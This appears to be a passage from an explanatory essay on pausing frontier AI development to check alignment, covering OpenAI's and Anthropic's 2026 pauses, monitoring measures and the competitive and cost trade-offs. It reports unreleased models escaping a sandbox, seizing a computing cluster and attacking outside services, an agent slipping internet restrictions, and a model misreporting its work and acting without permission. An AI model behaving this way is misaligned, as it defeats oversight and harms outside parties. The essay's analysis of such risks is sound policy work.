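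Perplexity is quick to measure, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. A company could therefore stay below a threshold based on perplexity alone while making its agents much more capable, for example by training them to reason better. Detecting those gains would depend on the other evaluations, some of which are long, faulty and easily gamed, which makes capability gains hard to confirm. Webtekno also notes that Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce the limits.

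Monitorability is a sensible first condition because researchers can test it by planting misbehaviour and counting how often a monitor finds it. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the condition could constrain OpenAI's next models if the company applied it strictly. If a model passed, that would show researchers are likely to notice its misbehaviour, at least of the kinds they planted. They would still need separate evidence about how often the model misbehaves and whether they could stop it in time.

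Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute thinks it would be better not to build superintelligence yet. A rule against building it would limit how capable AI becomes, whereas a waiting period only delays new capabilities. Companies could keep improving models below the limit. The limit would not rise on a schedule, so nobody would have to reach a verdict by a particular month, which suits anyone who doubts that more waiting will produce decisive evidence. The limit would be hard to set because capability tests are uncertain and models are much stronger at some tasks than others.

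Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people, with limits that can change as confidence in safety grows. They say that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, no alignment finding would justify raising the limit without evidence that people could still oversee the resulting system.

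Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained why he thinks they can or how he would find out that he was wrong. If the most important tests are as indirect as Griffin suggests, a company could sincerely promise to stop and still never get the result that would make it do so.

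### What stopped in 2026, and what restarted

Both companies paused some of their work in 2026, which allows a limited test of what such pauses achieve. OpenAI first did so after an incident in July, when several copies of its unreleased models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated testing environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest level of concern about hacking ability.

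OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on tasks that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed these jobs one by one before they resumed. Some Astra training and tests already met the new standards, but many jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to upgraded environments. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety.

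During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Programs that inspect a model's internal activity now pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, and the company aims to alert someone within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

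OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Of all the pauses, this one came closest to a hold in the sense used here, because the company stopped a large capability run and made its restart depend partly on alignment evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, dates the restart to 28 August, ten days after the company announced that the run was on hold.

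Ten days is enough time for many short experiments but not for a long trial of a deployed model. Help Net Security's account lists what OpenAI wanted to learn but not what result would have kept the run on hold. Apollo's tests of Astra were still inconclusive when OpenAI released the model six days after the restart. The smaller runs may well have justified a restart under the new safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether those runs settled an alignment question or made the remaining doubt seem tolerable.

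A second pause began in September, after an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. By 18 November it had decided to train frontier models without live internet access and was using teams of its strongest models to search for ways out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In December, Webtekno reported that it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended.

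OpenAI made a separate decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to give the same base model more RL and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

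In this case, alignment tests did quickly change a decision. But they gave OpenAI a reason for caution, and a company needs less evidence to withhold a model than to trust it. Cancelling a release also doesn't hold capabilities still if training continues on the same base model. Sellitto says companies' internal models are sometimes weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about, and may pose the gravest dangers.

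Anthropic stopped work at a different stage, postponing pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted this and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for part of the delay.

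The company used the time mostly to improve security and monitoring. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, where they are harder to steal. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

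These measures are valuable, but they don't confirm an alignment finding. Neither Help Net Security's account of OpenAI's August pause nor The Straits Times' account of Anthropic's delay describes a finding that was in doubt beforehand and was confirmed during the extra time. OpenAI collected alignment evidence in August, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists alignment, interpretability and better evaluation among the uses Amodei had in mind for the time. But the most concrete published results concern security. Engineers can find a vulnerability, repair it and repeat the attack within days, so security was the area most likely to show results after a few weeks.

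Better security could still help validation later. The most informative alignment tests give a model real opportunities to misbehave, and researchers can run more of these safely if the model can't reach the internet and a monitor can stop it within minutes. When OpenAI has its own models try to escape, for example, a breach of the first barrier need not be harmful if the others hold. A stronger sandbox eases Griffin's trade-off between direct and safe tests, at least until models are capable enough to escape it.

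The pauses provide much less evidence about what a hold of six months or a year would achieve. They lasted weeks, left much of the companies' capability research running and, at OpenAI, began as responses to security failures. A longer hold planned around alignment questions might produce better evidence, or it might confirm that waiting doesn't resolve them.

### Rivals who carry on

The most common objection to a hold is that competitors will use it to overtake whoever stops. Rodriguez points out that this risk grows as AI automates research. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six weeks. If the rival progresses at the usual rate, the lead falls to a month and a half. If the rival's agents have made its research three times as fast, it makes four and a half months of progress and finishes a month and a half ahead. A hold that begins late in the automation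 of research may therefore set a company back much further relative to its rivals than the same hold would today.

The objection is stronger if the more careful company is the one that stops, because the most capable models could then be left with someone who checks less. Fist and colleagues therefore require that their policies not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

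One response is to make a hold conditional on what rivals do. In September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic release no new model at its highest levels until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another company caught up. Anthropic would give up only as much of its lead as it could spare, but it would face the most pressure to resume when rivals were advancing fastest, which may also be the most dangerous time. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders would rather bind every company to common rules. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. Amodei wants federal law to enforce such rules because companies can't guarantee compliance by themselves.

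National rivalry is harder to resolve. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei would keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft, so that democratic countries could slow down without losing their lead. This may gain time, but it gives China a reason to see the slowdown as a strategy against it. By November, Amodei could point to a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, but neither stops a training run in either country.

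The 2026 pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that no leading company will ever stop first. OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted valuable work without a promise that the other would do the same. But OpenAI says its September pause did hurt it competitively, and the known interruptions were too short or too limited to show what either company would do if it began to fall behind.

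### Work that serves both purposes

Even if companies could agree to stop capabilities work, a critic might doubt that they could separate it from the alignment work they would continue. For example, a tool that explains a model's internal workings may also help researchers find a way to improve the model. Allowing all such research would let some capability gains continue, but banning everything that might improve a model would also stop much alignment research.

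The August pause shows how a broad rule can restrict alignment work as well as capabilities work. OpenAI stopped certain kinds of computing because they were insecure, whatever their purpose. It then gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into secured environments, so the pause had probably affected that work too. This side effect would be a serious drawback in a hold meant to speed up alignment checks, though OpenAI's alternative was to keep running insecure systems.

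A workable hold could restrict the largest training runs and the use of new models as capability researchers, while permitting experiments on existing models. The company would not need to classify every idea by its purpose. If an alignment experiment produced a more capable model, the company could keep it out of capability research until the hold ended. Some improvements would get past the hold, particularly small ones that no test would detect. In the example at the start of this section, stopping pre-training and RL but not the search for better methods would cut progress from one point a month to 0.3. After six months, the gap would be 1.8 points instead of 6.

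Staffing gives some further evidence that the two kinds of work are separable enough. Anthropic could identify engineers who had been expanding its models' capabilities and move them to safety and security teams. Their new work may still occasionally improve capabilities, but a company that moves its people and computing power this way has changed its main goal.

### A jump after the hold

Stopping the large training runs doesn't stop new ideas or deliveries of chips. A company could use the hold to find better methods in small experiments, then apply them all to its next model. With the same invented figures, six months of saved-up methods would add 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points. If the next training run would normally have added one point, the first model after the hold would be 2.8 points ahead of the last model before it, and larger computing clusters could add more.

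Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expects something like this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei's remark that smaller research will make up part of Anthropic's delay supports the same concern.

The company's model would still be less capable than if work had never stopped, since six months at full speed would have added six points. But reviewers who had just caught up would have to judge a model nearly three times as far from the last one as usual, so their existing evidence would be less informative about it. A company could avoid this by introducing the saved improvements a few at a time and repeating its tests after each batch. OpenAI's smaller training runs before its largest one show how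 this might begin, but a competitor under no such rule could use all its improvements at once.

Rodriguez considers a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power that any company may use to train a model. This would limit jumps in capability caused by stockpiled chips but not those caused by better methods. If researchers double the efficiency of training each year, a company could train the same model with half the computing power by the end of the year, so the ceiling would have to halve to have the same effect.

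### Evidence about today's models

During a hold, researchers learn about the models they have, but the next generation may behave differently. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra within about a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra and found it more deceptive than its predecessor and less careful about the limits of its authority. Even a careful validation of the earlier model's honesty would not have held for the next version.

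OpenAI discovered the regression, however, because its tests still worked on the new model even though the earlier results no longer held. A hold will therefore probably have more lasting value if researchers use it to improve tests, monitors and audits than if they use it to certify one model. They can also measure how well findings carry over between the generations they already have. If a method that works on generation 8 fails on generations 9 and 10, they learn that it doesn't carry over reliably without having to build generation 11.

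Choosing when to begin a hold also involves a trade-off. Amodei thinks calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because studying that year's models to understand dangerous agents would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. The later a hold begins, the more relevant its evidence is to still stronger models. But Rodriguez observes that a company that waits for a dangerous model has already built something that thieves could steal or that might escape. Several short holds at increasing levels of capability would spread this risk better than one long hold at a level chosen in advance, if each is long enough for the checks people care about.

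### The cost of delay

Even if a hold works perfectly, the delay also deprives people of the benefits that better AI would have brought. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to greatly speed up such cures.

For a rough estimate of how much a hold must reduce risk to be worthwhile, suppose that each day of delay loses one day of the benefits of more advanced AI, and that a catastrophe would lose 100 years of them, or 36,500 days. A 180-day hold is then worthwhile on average if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 180/36,500, or about 0.5 percentage points. Christiano thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry something like an even chance of an AI takeover. On that estimate, the hold would need to remove only about a hundredth of the risk, compared with about half if the risk were 1 per cent.

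The calculation assumes that the hold makes AI safer. It will not if the checks are inconclusive and researchers invent no better methods, and it could increase the risk if a careless rival takes the lead. But people can keep using existing models during a hold, and Rodriguez thinks they have barely begun to exploit them. Companies could spend part of the time applying those models to medicine and science, as Fist and colleagues recommend, which would recover some of the benefits that the delay postpones.
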